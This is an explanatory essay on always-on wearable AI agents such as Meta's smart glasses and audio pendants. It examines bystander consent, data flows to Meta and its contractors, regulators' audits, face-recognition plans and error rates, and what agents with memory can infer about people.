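# Always-on wearable AI agents and the consent of the people they observe

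## Wearable agents, bystanders and what consent requires

A wearable AI agent is an assistant that uses data from sensors on a person's body to answer questions, build up a memory or carry out tasks. Its best-known form is a pair of glasses with a camera and microphones in the frame. The wearer is the person who wears and controls the device, and a bystander is anyone else it senses, whether a friend across the table or a stranger walking past. The device also captures bystanders' faces and voices, although only the wearer bought it and accepted its terms.

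*Smart glasses and data protection*, a 2019 technology report from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), listed among its concerns that people who do not use the glasses can neither consent nor get proper information. The EDPS raised this early, when it estimated that smart glasses played only a marginal role in everyday life.

That estimate is out of date. EssilorLuxottica, the Franco-Italian company that makes Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses with Meta, sold more than 7 million AI glasses in 2025, according to its *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026). By February 2025 it had sold 2 million Ray-Ban Meta glasses since their launch in late 2023, according to Road to VR's *Meta Sold Over 7 Million Smart Glasses Last Year* (2026). Growth has since slowed. EssilorLuxottica's *Q2/H1 2026 Results* (2026) reports that revenue from AI glasses almost doubled in the second quarter of 2026, while its *Chiffre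 d'affaires T3* (2026) gives 20% growth for the third. The later rate covers all wearables, including Nuance Audio glasses for people with hearing loss, but the Reuters report in KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries* also describes a slowdown in the Ray-Ban Meta line itself. It adds that Google plans to launch its own AI glasses by the end of 2026.

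### The devices and the steps they share

Most AI glasses look like ordinary ones. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve products from companies including Meta, Xiaomi and Huawei. All have at least three microphones, and half have a display in front of the eye. Disclosed camera resolutions range from 8 to 16 megapixels.

An audio pendant is a microphone on a cord or clip, with no camera. It picks up speech over many hours and passes it to software that transcribes and summarises it. The electrodes in muscle-sensing wristbands measure only the wearer. The band that goes with Meta's display glasses detects electrical signals in the wrist, and Built In's *Meta Glasses* describes wearers using it to write messages, scroll or zoom in on a photo with small hand gestures. The band affects bystanders indirectly, because a slight finger movement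 can replace a spoken command or a hand raised to the frame, which people nearby might have noticed.

These devices all follow the same sequence of steps: sense, interpret, remember, act. *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that carries out all four steps using Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. The camera delivers 24 frames a second, and a phone app sends about one frame a second, along with sound from the microphone, to Google's Gemini model, which interprets the pictures and speech. When the wearer wants something done, Gemini passes the task to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can browse the web, write email and manage a calendar, and that keeps a memory for later requests. A wearer can hold up a product, ask about its price and reviews, and have it added to an Amazon cart without touching a screen.

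A device may capture and process a signal without retaining it. Yuan and colleagues explain that some glasses have a low-power chip that continuously monitors sound for the wake word, the phrase that activates the assistant, while the main processor stays dormant. A wearer may therefore truthfully tell a bystander that the glasses aren't recording, even though the microphone is always on.

### Command, session and continuous sensing

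How much a device takes in depends largely on how long its sensors run each time the wearer makes a decision.

With capture on command, the wearer starts each capture by pressing a button or speaking a phrase. If the wearer of Meta's glasses asks about something in view, the glasses send a photo to Meta's cloud and speak the answer. The request, image and answer then stay available in the wearer's app, according to Meta's instructions. But by default the microphone stays on for a while after each request in case the wearer has another, according to Meta's page on that setting.

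The wearer starts an open session with one command, and the sensors then run until the wearer pauses or ends it. Meta's *How to use live AI on AI glasses* states that the camera and microphone stay active throughout so that the assistant can respond faster and refer to what the wearer sees. With autocapture, another Meta feature, the AI also chooses what to film. The glasses continuously take low-resolution images, and the AI starts a video clip when it recognises a moment worth keeping, such as a birthday cake or a soccer goal. Meta's *How to use autocapture on AI glasses* suggests sessions of 15 to 30 minutes for most people.

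Many pendants sense continuously for as long as the wearer has them on, with no session to open. Continuous sensing with cameras was still at the prototype stage in July 2026, when Meta was testing glasses that could take a photo every few seconds and sample audio throughout the day. The News International's *Meta is testing AI smart glasses that remember your day* (2026) relays the Financial Times's original report, along with Meta's assurance that it would not store the raw footage. Battery life currently limits continuous camera use. Liu and colleagues call VisionClaw always-on, but the four team members who lived with it together logged 25.8 hours over 55 days of use, or about 28 minutes a day. Their evidence is therefore more about long sessions than continuous sensing.

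For bystanders, the practical difference between recording on command, in sessions and continuously is whether anyone has a chance to ask for their consent. With commands, the wearer can ask before each capture. With sessions, the wearer can ask at the start, but people who arrive later miss the request. With continuous sensing, there is no such chance unless the wearer stops to ask at every encounter.

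### Five conditions of consent, tried on a passer-by

Consent can change what an act amounts to, as when permission makes someone entering a house a guest rather than an intruder. Medical ethics and data protection have both had to work out when consent has this effect, and the legal definitions share most of their elements. Consent must be informed, so the person knows what she is agreeing to, and prior, so she agrees before it happens. It must be specific to a particular purpose. It must also be free, so she can refuse without penalty, and revocable, so she can change her mind afterwards.

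Suppose a woman passes a wearer on the pavement while his glasses are running an open session. She is in view for perhaps four seconds.

To be informed, a bystander would have to recognise the glasses as smart glasses. CNIL's *Smart glasses* (2026), a public warning from the French data protection authority, calls this very difficult, because the frames resemble ordinary ones and the recording light has a limited range and does not come on for every use. Even if she sees the light, she learns only that a camera is working, not whether the pictures stay on the glasses, go to a company's servers or feed a memory that the wearer can search next year.

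Timing alone rules out prior consent, because a bystander is already in the frame by the time she could notice the device. One VisionClaw user decided partway through a casual conversation that it was worth keeping and said "save this conversation to memory", which worked because the system had been taking in the audio all along. A wearer who asks permission at that point can still get consent to keep the conversation, but the audio has already been captured.

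Her agreement would also have to be specific. She might not mind appearing in the background of a holiday video but object strongly to the same footage being used to train a commercial model. In their compendium *Smart glasses*, the G7's privacy regulators write that improving AI models is a separate purpose from the one for which the glasses collected the data, and that a company needs a separate legal ground for it. She could not choose between purposes in four seconds on a pavement.

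Consent is free only if a bystander can say no and go on with her day. Her only way to refuse is to cross the road, and she can do that only if she spots the glasses from far enough away. If she has to avoid the street to avoid the sensors, staying on it is poor evidence that she consented.

A bystander would struggle to revoke consent because she does not know who the wearer is. He can review and delete the transcripts of his sessions in an app, but she has no account. According to CNIL's G7 compendium, people who are unaware that a device collected their data will not think to use their rights to see or erase it. The regulators conclude that getting consent from people in the background can be "practically impossible".

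The passer-by's case fails every test of consent, largely regardless of the wearer's manners. A considerate wearer can ask a friend, explain what the assistant keeps and take the glasses off if the friend objects, but he cannot do that with everyone on a street. He does not necessarily wrong everyone he passes, though. People look at one another in the street all day, and nobody thinks they need permission. Consent matters only when a use of information requires permission, so the argument needs an account of which uses do.

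### Contextual integrity

Privacy researchers most often use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, set out in "Privacy as Contextual Integrity" (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). Nissenbaum holds that privacy is intact when information flows as the norms of its setting lead people to expect. She does not equate privacy with secrecy or with a person's control over facts about themselves. Five things describe a flow: the subject of the information, its sender, its recipient, the kind of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as confidence, sale or legal duty. Nissenbaum calls these terms the transmission principle. A patient's diagnosis passes properly from patient to doctor, but it is a violation if the doctor passes the same diagnosis to the patient's employer.

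For example, a wearer sits with a friend in a café while an open session runs on the glasses. A stranger at the next table is talking quietly on the phone about a medical test. A barista working behind the counter is in view of the camera for most of the hour.

A stranger taking a phone call in a café knows that people nearby might overhear. Café customers accept this because their neighbours usually pretend not to listen and soon forget. If someone's glasses pick up the call and an assistant transcribes it, the subject and the words are the same, but the recipients now include the wearer's future self and perhaps a company, and what would have been overheard in passing becomes searchable text. Letting others see or hear you in public is therefore different from agreeing to be recorded. Going out makes a person visible, but agreement is an act directed at a particular flow of information,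 and the stranger has not agreed to this one.

Friends confide in each other with an understanding of who else will hear what they say, and a wearable assistant unsettles that understanding even if the wearer never shares a word. The friend can at least object, but the barista is in a worse position because leaving would mean leaving work. Customers may watch a barista make coffee, but a regular whose glasses run every morning unintentionally builds a record of when the barista works and whom they chat with, which is a different kind of information from a single glimpse.

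A known weakness of Nissenbaum's theory is that it relies on existing norms, and people disagree about what the norms are for devices this new. The theory favors established norms by default, but allows a new practice to replace them if it better serves the purposes of the setting and wider moral values. By that test, there is a strong case for glasses that read the menu aloud to a blind customer, and a weaker one for a recording that the wearer keeps in case it proves useful. For cases in between, the theory identifies which change in the flow of information the two sides disagree about, but it will not always settle the disagreement.

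### The case that the street is already public

Many people would say that none of this needs permission. The American legal scholar William Prosser gave the classic statement of this view in his 1960 article "Privacy", writing that a photograph taken in the street differs little from a full written description of something that anyone present was free to look at. Street photography, news reporting and tourists' snapshots all depend on this principle. Society also adapted years ago when phones put a camera in nearly every pocket. Manufacturers can add that glasses make recording more obvious than phones do. Meta (2026) points out that its glasses have carried a light that blinks when the wearer takes photos or videos for the gallery, while mobile phones and action cameras have none.

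Much of this is right and consistent with contextual integrity. Being seen is a normal information flow on a street, and appearing in the background of a stranger's photo has become one too. A wearer who takes a single picture of a cathedral does roughly what a tourist with a phone does. But if the wearer asks the assistant about the cathedral, the picture goes to Meta's cloud. Meta then receives an image of the people in front of the building, which doesn't happen when the picture stays in a tourist's camera roll.

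Prosser's comparison of a photograph to a written description of one public sight weakens as the sensing becomes continuous. It assumes a photographer who picks a subject and makes a visible gesture. CNIL observes that a phone has to be taken out and pointed, whereas glasses film whatever their wearer looks at. At VisionClaw's rate of about one frame a second, an hour in the café yields some 3,600 pictures, most of which the wearer never chose to take.

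People forget, and old photographs used to be hard to search, but AI analysis also removes these limits. One VisionClaw user, after importing years of personal logs into the agent's memory, could ask "When did I meet him for the first time?" while out walking. That question is harmless between friends but would be less so if it were about the stranger from the next table. Japanese courts have drawn a similar line, according to CNIL's G7 compendium. They tend to dismiss complaints about fixed surveillance cameras unless someone installed the camera to track a particular person. Glasses that combine AI, face recognition and location data make it possible to follow an individual from place to place, which counts heavily towards finding a violation.

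An agent can also act on what it senses. Liu and colleagues contrast the old worry that a person might be recording with a new one, that "that person's AI might be identifying and searching me". They suspect that bystanders will experience the two differently, and they call for separate research because their own trial drew only on the experience of wearers. CNIL forecasts a society so full of sensors that people censor themselves because anyone might be recording. The devices have already changed what a single glance can collect, but whether that forecast comes true depends on how many people wear them and how they use them.

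## What the devices capture and where the data goes

Suppose the wearer in the café asks, "Hey Meta, what kind of cake is that?" while the barista stands behind the cake and the stranger at the next table is still on the phone about the medical test. Within seconds, the glasses send the question and a picture through a phone to Meta's servers, and the wearer gets an answer. Contractors may later review the question and picture, and both may become training data.

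### How Hamburg examined the glasses

Hamburg's data protection authority, which oversees Meta's services in Germany, published an audit of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses on 10 September 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), investigators set up the glasses in a lab, paired them with a Google Pixel 7 phone and intercepted the traffic between Meta's companion app and its servers. They unpacked the app to see what it stores on the phone and took the frame apart to reach the memory chip. In March and April 2026 they also used Meta's own account tools to request the data the company had logged.

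The teardown covered the first-generation model from 2023, as Reuter (2026) also reports in *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*. The authority also examined the second generation, notably when it tested the recording light, which it found hard to see. *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen* (Nicolaus, 2026) criticises the audit for being vague about some of its methods, including the distances and angles from which the investigators judged the light. The findings on menus and logs are easier to check because any owner can open the same app.

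The investigators could not read the memory chip, which had no accessible contact points and did not work with standard adapters, so they could not tell what data stays on the glasses. Encryption also hid most of the traffic. The one channel they could decrypt carried diagnostic data every time the app synced, including the phone's model, its operating system version and a persistent device identifier, but nothing about the barista. The encryption protects the barista's picture from anyone snooping on the café's Wi-Fi, but it also kept the investigators from seeing which pictures and sounds went to Meta.

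### From the wake phrase to the phone

Because the five microphones stay on to catch the wake phrase, Hamburg's investigators tested how reliably the glasses responded only to the wearer. "Hey Meta" or "OK Meta" started a recording almost only when the wearer said it, which the authority attributed to microphone placement. False activations were rare and came from similar-sounding words such as "metamorphosis", and the system generally detected the error and stopped.

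This means the stranger on the phone is unlikely to set off the glasses by accident. But the test measured only who can start a recording, so it doesn't show whose voices the recording captures. Hamburg's legal analysis assumes that the microphones can pick up identifiable third parties once the glasses are active.

A false activation also matters more than it used to. UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses* reports that when Meta introduced visual questions in early 2024, the wearer had to say "Hey Meta, look and tell me" before the assistant took a picture. Late that year, Meta changed the software so that the assistant works out from the question whether it needs the camera. The wearer in the café can now ask about the cake in ordinary words, but if the glasses wrongly detect the wake phrase, they may take a picture that nobody asked for. If each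 of the 7 million pairs sold in 2025 falsely activated once a month, there would be 84 million false activations a year, although most would presumably not result in a picture.

The 12-megapixel camera then captures the cake, the barista's face and perhaps a name badge. According to PPC Land, the system detects the faces in some images and covers each with a masking circle before storing those images locally. Thuringia's data protection authority (TLfDI), answering a question about wearing smart glasses on hospital duty, wrote that the glasses can save a capture on the paired phone or send it through the phone to Meta for processing (*Anfrage zur datenschutzrechtlichen Zulässigkeit von Smart Glasses im Krankenhausdienst*, 2026).

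Ordinary photos and videos go to the wearer's phone. UploadVR reports that neither Meta nor its contractors view these files and that Meta does not train AI on them. The wearer can delete them like any other picture. A question to the assistant goes to Meta, even if the wearer thinks of both as using the camera. The barista cannot tell whether the wearer has taken a photo or asked the assistant a question.

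Some traces of the question remain accessible to the wearer. Hamburg found an interaction log that timestamps each stage of a voice command, from listening to processing to finished, and stores the text the assistant read aloud. That text is harmless for the question about the cake, but if the wearer had asked what the woman at the next table was reading, the log would contain a written description of her. Panta, Alsmadi and Baggili (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence*, expect the glasses to become increasingly relevant to civil and criminal investigations, though they note that existing forensic tools do not yet support them. The police or a court may therefore one day read such a log.

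### What Meta keeps and what the wearer can delete

Because the traffic is encrypted, the best evidence of what happens to the data at Meta is what the company shows its users. A wearer who wants to erase the question about the cake has to delete it from both the Meta AI chat history and a separate "Voice Activity Log" in a different menu. In autumn 2025 Hamburg's testers could not delete the chat history in bulk. Meta did not add a "Delete All Chats" button until spring 2026, and the button does not delete the copy in the log.

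Other controls have similar gaps. If a wearer withdraws consent to the storage of voice recordings, Meta stops saving new ones but keeps the old ones until the wearer deletes them. The app's "Data & Privacy" section offers only a data export, while the setting for voice storage is several menus deep under the device settings. Hamburg treated all this as a failure of transparency and control. A patient wearer can still find the setting, but the barista has no such menu.

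Meta may also use the question to train its models. Since May 2025 it has trained on European users' interactions with its AI unless they object, and according to PPC Land it calls the resulting material "Flywheel data". People who appear in someone else's interactions can also object, but the procedure is more cumbersome than the wearer's and does not cover data Meta has already used. Hamburg cites a 2024 opinion in which the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, found that personal data can become embedded in a model's parameters and that people can sometimes extract it. Deleting a chat would not remove that data from the model, whether it concerns the wearer or someone else.

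Meta also announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with Meta AI to personalise advertising from that December, PPC Land reports. This affects the wearer more than the barista, because the advertisements go to the wearer's account. But a wearer who asks about a friend's pram or a colleague's medicine is giving an advertising system information about someone else.

### The reviewers in Nairobi

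In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that people also look at some of this material. Their investigation drew on interviews with more than 30 employees of Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi that Meta had hired to label data. According to The Decoder, the workers label, describe and categorise objects in images and videos to train Meta's AI. eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments* reports that they also read transcripts of conversations with the assistant to check whether it answered correctly.

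The workers described seeing people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, as well as bank cards and private documents. Fortune (2026) reported in March that one of them doubted the people filmed knew about it, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording". If that is right, some wearers didn't know their glasses were recording, so they couldn't warn a partner or guest in the room.

According to Vallance's *Regulator contacts Meta over workers watching intimate AI glasses videos*, Meta told the BBC that, to improve the product, contractors sometimes review content that people share with Meta AI. The company added that it first filters the data to protect privacy, for instance by blurring faces. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see* states that nobody anonymised the footage, whereas the workers UploadVR cites said that the filter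 was imperfect and left other intimate details visible. A filter that often works and sometimes fails would fit both Meta's statement and the workers' testimony. Even with a perfect filter, friends could recognise the barista from the café, the apron and the time of day.

The interviews are good evidence that intimate material reached reviewers, because many employees were interviewed and Meta did not deny that reviews took place. They are weak evidence of how often this happened, because some interviewees had worked on projects other than the glasses, and accounts of the worst images don't show what a typical image contained. Sama had strict security, including a ban on bringing recording devices to work, which made it harder for images to leave the building.

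It is less clear how much choice wearers had, though none of the reported settings gives the people in the images a say. Fortune wrote that the images came from users who opted in to sharing data for training. UploadVR reports that Meta AI users cannot opt out of human review, and The Decoder that they cannot switch off the AI processing. Hamburg found that training is on by default in Europe until the user objects. Some of the disagreement may come from conflating separate uses (processing a question, having a person grade the answer, and training a model on it) and from differences in the rules between regions.

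Amazon, Google and Apple have, like Meta, used contractors to check the accuracy of their voice assistants, according to UploadVR. After a similar scandal in 2019, Apple made human review of Siri conversations opt-in, which shows that a company can run an assistant without reviewing everyone's conversations by default. A kitchen speaker, however, picks up only sound from one room, while glasses also collect pictures wherever the wearer goes.

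Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation, and on 16 April Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice of redundancy. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. Sama said it had not heard of any shortfall, and Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement alleged that Meta was punishing the workers for speaking out. Regulators in Britain and Kenya opened inquiries. American customers sued Meta over its privacy advertising, and Fortune (2026) reported in September that an amended complaint also covers bystanders.

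Human contractors could still review images sent to Meta AI after the contract ended, according to a Guardian investigation relayed in August 2026 by Gizchina's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have a SERIOUS Privacy Problem You Should Know About*.

### When nobody has to ask a question

Every capture described so far began with a request, or with one the glasses wrongly detected. Meta's "super-sensing" prototype glasses would remove that step by taking a photo every few seconds. Fortune (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reported in July that executives had discussed leaving the recording light off while the continuous features run. At one photo every five seconds, ten hours of wear would produce 7,200 photos, and an hour at the counter would put the barista in several hundred of them. Any product Meta sells may differ from this prototype.

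Audio pendants already work this way with sound, although they vary in what they keep. Bee, a small microphone worn on the wrist or clipped to clothing, listens unless the wearer mutes it. When Amazon agreed to buy the company in July 2025, Bee's stated policy was not to save the audio, but its app kept what the software learned about the wearer. The Limitless pendant built a searchable archive of the wearer's day. Meta bought Limitless in December 2025, and the pendant is no longer sold to new customers. Plaud's NotePin is closer to a dictation machine. It records when the wearer starts it and keeps both the audio and the transcript.

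In each case the wearer manages the archive, and much of it is what other people said. If a friend asks a Plaud user to delete last week's conversation, the user has one file to delete. If a device has reduced the conversation to a few stored facts, the friend would first have to find out which facts came from her.

### Sensing without storing

Manufacturers often answer such worries by distinguishing sensing from recording. Meta made this kind of argument when it promised not to store the raw footage from its prototype. On this view, a recording is a copy that someone can play back, so a device that processes a signal and immediately discards it has not recorded anyone.

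That is a good argument for some features. The chip that waits for the wake phrase has to process the stranger's phone call to check for "Hey Meta", and if the sound disappears a moment later, the stranger has lost nothing. Meta's "conversation focus", which amplifies the voice of the person the wearer is talking to in a noisy place, does all its processing on the glasses (Bode, 2026). The voice reaches its intended listener, much as it would through a hearing aid. In Nissenbaum's terms, the recipient and the kind of information have not changed. It would be odd to require a hard-of-hearing person to get consent before turning the feature on.

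The argument is much weaker for an assistant with a memory. An AI must keep some record, whether a transcript, a summary or a set of extracted facts, to tell the wearer next month what someone said today, so the word "raw" is important in Meta's assurance. Keeping only text gives people some protection because it removes their faces and voices, and a short summary might leave the stranger out altogether. But if the transcript includes the date of her biopsy, deleting the audio does little to protect her.

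Data missing from one place can also be stored in another. The picture of the cake may never appear in the wearer's gallery while Meta keeps the question in two logs and a contractor grades the answer. A wearer who tells the barista that the glasses didn't save anything may mistakenly believe it.

Some uses harm the person observed even if the device deletes the image immediately. For example, an assistant may already have told the wearer who a stranger is and where she works.

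A bystander also cannot check a promise not to store data, and has to rely on the wearer, who relies on Meta. Hamburg's investigators had a lab, a dismantled frame and legal rights of access, and they still could not read the memory chip or most of the traffic. The company can change the software after making the promise. An update in late 2024 widened the range of questions that trigger the camera on Meta glasses people already owned.

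## How an agent identifies people and draws conclusions about them

Software only needs to find the barista's face, a step engineers call "detection", to cover it with a masking circle. Giving the wearer the barista's name also requires "identification", which means matching the face to a known person by comparing it with stored faces. Many cameras detect faces without identifying anyone.

### From a face to a name

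Identifying someone by face usually takes four steps. A detection model finds each face in the picture, and the software cuts it out and straightens it. A neural network then turns the cut-out into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding or faceprint. Next, the software measures the distance between this faceprint and each one in a gallery, a stored set of faceprints of people it can already name. Finally, it counts the nearest one as a match only if the distance is within a set threshold.

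The network learns from examples how to turn a picture of a face into a list of numbers. The Google researchers Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin trained *FaceNet* (2015) on sets of three pictures, two of one person and one of somebody else. They adjusted it until the lists for the same person were closer together than the lists for different people. No single number stands for a feature such as the width of a nose. Only the distances between lists carry meaning, so such a network can compare people who were not in its training data.

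The threshold is necessary because some entry in the gallery is always the nearest. Without it, the agent would give the stranger on the phone the name of whichever of the wearer's friends she most resembles. A stricter threshold leads to fewer wrong names, but the agent fails to recognize more friends, such as those in poor light or with a new beard.

Software has to compute a faceprint and compare it with the stored ones before it can establish that a face is not in the gallery. A feature that names only the wearer's friends would therefore still measure bystanders' faces.

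Software identifies people by voice in much the same way. It separates speech from background noise, sorts it by speaker, and turns each speaker's sound into a voiceprint, a list of numbers that reflects the voice rather than the words. It then compares that voiceprint with stored ones. Transcription tools often skip the comparison and label people "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". If the wearer types in a name and the software keeps the voiceprint, it can recognise that person next time. Noise and people talking over one another make recognition harder, but a microphone also picks up people outside the camera's view.

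An agent can also learn a name without biometrics. It may read a badge, or find "lunch with Priya" in the wearer's calendar and then hear someone greet a Priya at one o'clock. If it links that name to a face or voice, it can add the person to the gallery without the wearer deliberately doing so.

### How often the name would be wrong

Suppose a search for a stranger's face produces a false match once in 1,000 tries. An agent that checks 200 strangers a day would give a wrong name about once every five days. If the wearer also meets ten friends a day and the agent recognises them all, it would give about 50 right names for each wrong one. In a city where the wearer knows nobody, every name it gives would be wrong.

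False matches become much more likely as the gallery grows. If each comparison between two different people has a probability *f* of a false match, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false match in a search through *N* people is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With 100 friends in the gallery and *f* at one in 100,000, this gives the one in 1,000 used above. With 10,000 people and the same threshold, it is almost 10%, or about 19 wrong names a day. With a million, practically every stranger would match somebody. A company offering a large gallery would have to make the threshold much stricter, and the agent would then miss more of the people it should recognise.

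False positive rates also differ between demographic groups. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested face recognition algorithms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2019 and found that these rates often differed by factors of 10 to more than 100. At ten times the illustrative rate, the agent would give two wrong names a day instead of one every five days. The institute tested the algorithms largely on photographs such as visa and police pictures, so its rates do not carry over directly to partly hidden faces seen by a wearable camera.

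### The Harvard demonstration

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that a wearer could identify strangers using products already on sale to the public. They streamed video from Ray-Ban Meta glasses to Instagram, where their program picked out faces and submitted them to PimEyes, a search engine that finds other pictures of the same face online. A language model searched the resulting web pages for a name, and the program looked that name up in public databases. Collins (2026), in *Your Glasses Shouldn’t Be Able to Dox Me*, reports that the searches found people's names, home addresses, workplaces and relatives. The students then checked the details with several of these strangers without revealing their method.

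Several confirmed cases show that the method works on some people, but not how often it fails. It presumably does worse on people with few pictures online. The only thing the students needed from Meta was a camera, because the photos they matched faces against were on the public web. A manufacturer therefore can't prevent wearers from adding face recognition just by leaving it out of its glasses.

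The students did not release their code, and they published instructions for removing one's data from PimEyes and the databases. A bystander has to do this before the encounter, with companies she may never have heard of.

### The dormant software in Meta's app

Digital Trends reports that Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system in 2021 and deleted more than a billion faceprints. Meta also paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over that system under an Illinois biometric privacy law, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group.

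In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta was planning a feature for its glasses, internally called "Name Tag". MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026) summarises the plan, which would let wearers identify people and get information about them through the AI assistant. According to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026), engineers considered two versions. One would recognise only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms, and the other would recognise anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram. The second version would need a much larger gallery of faces, which raises the risk of error, and it would identify people the wearer has never met.

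EFF quotes an internal Meta document that proposed a launch in a "dynamic political environment", when critics would be busy elsewhere. More than 70 advocacy organisations urged Meta to abandon the idea. EPIC, a privacy organisation in Washington, asked federal and state authorities to investigate, and three US senators wrote to Meta for information.

On 4 June WIRED reported that much of the system was already in the Meta AI app, the phone app that runs the glasses. According to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, WIRED found three AI models that detected faces, cropped them and encoded them as biometric data, which the app could compare with a database on the phone. The app also contained a "Person recognised" alert for the wearer. It would have cropped, indexed and stored the faces it failed to recognise for later processing. Much of this had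 been in the app since January. A security researcher known as Buchodi published a technical analysis of the Android app on the same day and also found three models and a biometric database, according to Space Daily's *Meta's smart glasses companion app was downloaded more than 50 million times* (2026).

EFF then examined the app by static analysis, which means reading the program without running it, and found that the software reduced each face to 2,048 numbers. Another researcher tested the software by connecting a phone to a computer and adding a face to the database by hand. The glasses then detected that face when it came into view.

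Together these checks are strong evidence that Meta had built a working recogniser, but not that it identified people for ordinary customers. EFF called the code "present and active" but said consumers could not yet use it, and Android Authority's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026) described the feature as apparently not enabled. The figure of 50 million is also a count of phones rather than glasses, and many people use the app only as a chatbot.

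Meta changed its account within days. Its spokesman Andy Stone first told WIRED that "the feature does not exist", and its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, called the reporting dishonest. On 5 June, a day after the article, Meta removed nearly all the code in an update. Stone then described the feature as "purely exploratory". The company would not say whether it had planned the removal before the article appeared, how long the app would have kept pictures of unrecognised people, or whether it would have sent them to Meta's servers. EFF reported that Meta also declined to rule out bringing the system back.

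In the audit by Hamburg's authority, investigators found tables in the app's storage on their test phone with names such as "face_group" and "face_low_confidence_pair", but no entries in them. Nicolaus reports that the tables surprised the authority, which concluded that they laid the groundwork for a later feature but had no proof that recognition was running. Empty tables are to be expected if the software was dormant, so the audit is compatible with the June findings. They are also some evidence against the fear that the app was secretly collecting strangers' faceprints, though a test of one phone in a laboratory cannot settle the question. PPC Land dates Meta's removal of the software to late June, but EFF and The Next Web, both writing within days of the event, put it on 5 June.

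In July, Bosworth told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that Meta was still exploring face identification, for blind people and people with brain injuries (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). He described digital name tags for people the wearer knows and denied any plan for a central database of faces. This resembles the narrower of the two versions from February, and it had no launch date.

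### What memory adds

A faceprint can link encounters even if nobody knows whose it is. If the wearer buys coffee every morning, software can group the pictures of the barista as one unnamed person. By telling the wearer their name in March, the barista would unknowingly label everything the agent had stored about their shifts since the previous autumn.

Errors accumulate in the same way. The calculation above treats false matches as independent, but a barista who looks like the wearer's cousin will look like the cousin every day. The agent might then record months of encounters with the barista under the cousin's name, and later use those records to answer questions about the cousin.

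An agent with memory can also draw conclusions that no single picture supports. If a barista is absent from a café several times on the same weekday, then wears a headscarf and mentions feeling tired, the agent might suggest that the barista is having chemotherapy. It might be right, or the barista might have started an evening course and changed hairstyle. Either way, the agent's record now contains a medical guess about the barista.

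*EgoLife* (2025), by Yang, Liu and colleagues, tested parts of this ability using about 300 hours of video from six people who wore camera glasses while living together for a week. AI systems answered multiple-choice questions about the week, including some on habits and on relationships among the housemates. The best systems got a little over a third right, compared with the quarter expected from guessing among four options, and did no better on relationships than on the rest. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so the score is better read as a minimum for current agents than as an estimate of their ability.

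*EgoPrivacy* (Li et al., 2025) tested what models can infer from first-person video about the person wearing the camera. General-purpose models recovered attributes such as the wearer's identity, gender and race with 70 to 80% accuracy, without special training for the task. Bystanders are more visible in the footage than the wearer, so their visible attributes should be at least as easy to infer.

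Transcripts may reveal more than pictures. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues had language models infer personal attributes such as location, income and age from real Reddit users' comments. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time. Conversation differs from Reddit comments, but a pendant that transcribes months of it produces similar material about people who did not choose to write anything.

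None of these three studies tested whether an agent can infer a bystander's illness, and such inferences would probably produce many false alarms. Suppose one person in 100 has a condition, and an agent spots 90% of those who have it and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. Among 1,000 people, it would flag nine correctly and 99 wrongly, so only one flag in twelve would be right. Facial expressions are also an unreliable guide to mood. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2019 and found that angry people scowl only about 30% of the time, and that people also scowl for other reasons. An agent that noted "seemed angry" after each scowl would therefore label some people angry when they weren't.

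An agent's inference about someone can harm them whether or not it is correct. If it guesses that a barista is ill, it exposes something private if it is right, and may change how the wearer treats the barista even if it is wrong. A friend who suspected the same illness could at least ask the barista about it.

Some of the people in an agent's memory were never near the device. If a friend tells the wearer that her sister is leaving her husband, a pendant may store that as a fact about the sister. The sister would not see the device's light or hear a spoken warning. PPC Land reports that Hamburg counts discussing an identifiable person by name with Meta AI as processing that person's data. If the friend was exaggerating, the sister has no way to correct the entry. Software that condenses a conversation into short facts can also easily drop qualifiers such as "I think."

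Identification could in future also determine what the device records. Tom's Guide's *Meta files patent for AI facial recognition glasses that identify people* reports a patent filing for glasses that would recognise people around the wearer and start recording automatically. Many patents never become products, but if this one did, recording would no longer depend on the wearer's command, as it does today.

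### People who cannot recognise faces

Identification would help wearers who cannot recognise people by sight. Blind people often cannot tell who has come into a room until someone speaks. People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, see faces but cannot recognise them, sometimes including those of close relatives. Common estimates are that two or three people in 100 have the lifelong form. Brain injuries and dementia can also cause people to lose the ability later in life. Bosworth said that blind users' most frequent request was "who's in the room with me?", and that a veterans' group had asked for help remembering whom its members were talking to and how they knew them.

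This is a strong argument for some version of the feature. A sighted wearer recognises friends without asking their permission, and it would be hard to justify requiring a blind wearer to get consent from everyone in the room to do the same. The information the wearer receives is also what the friend would expect them to have.

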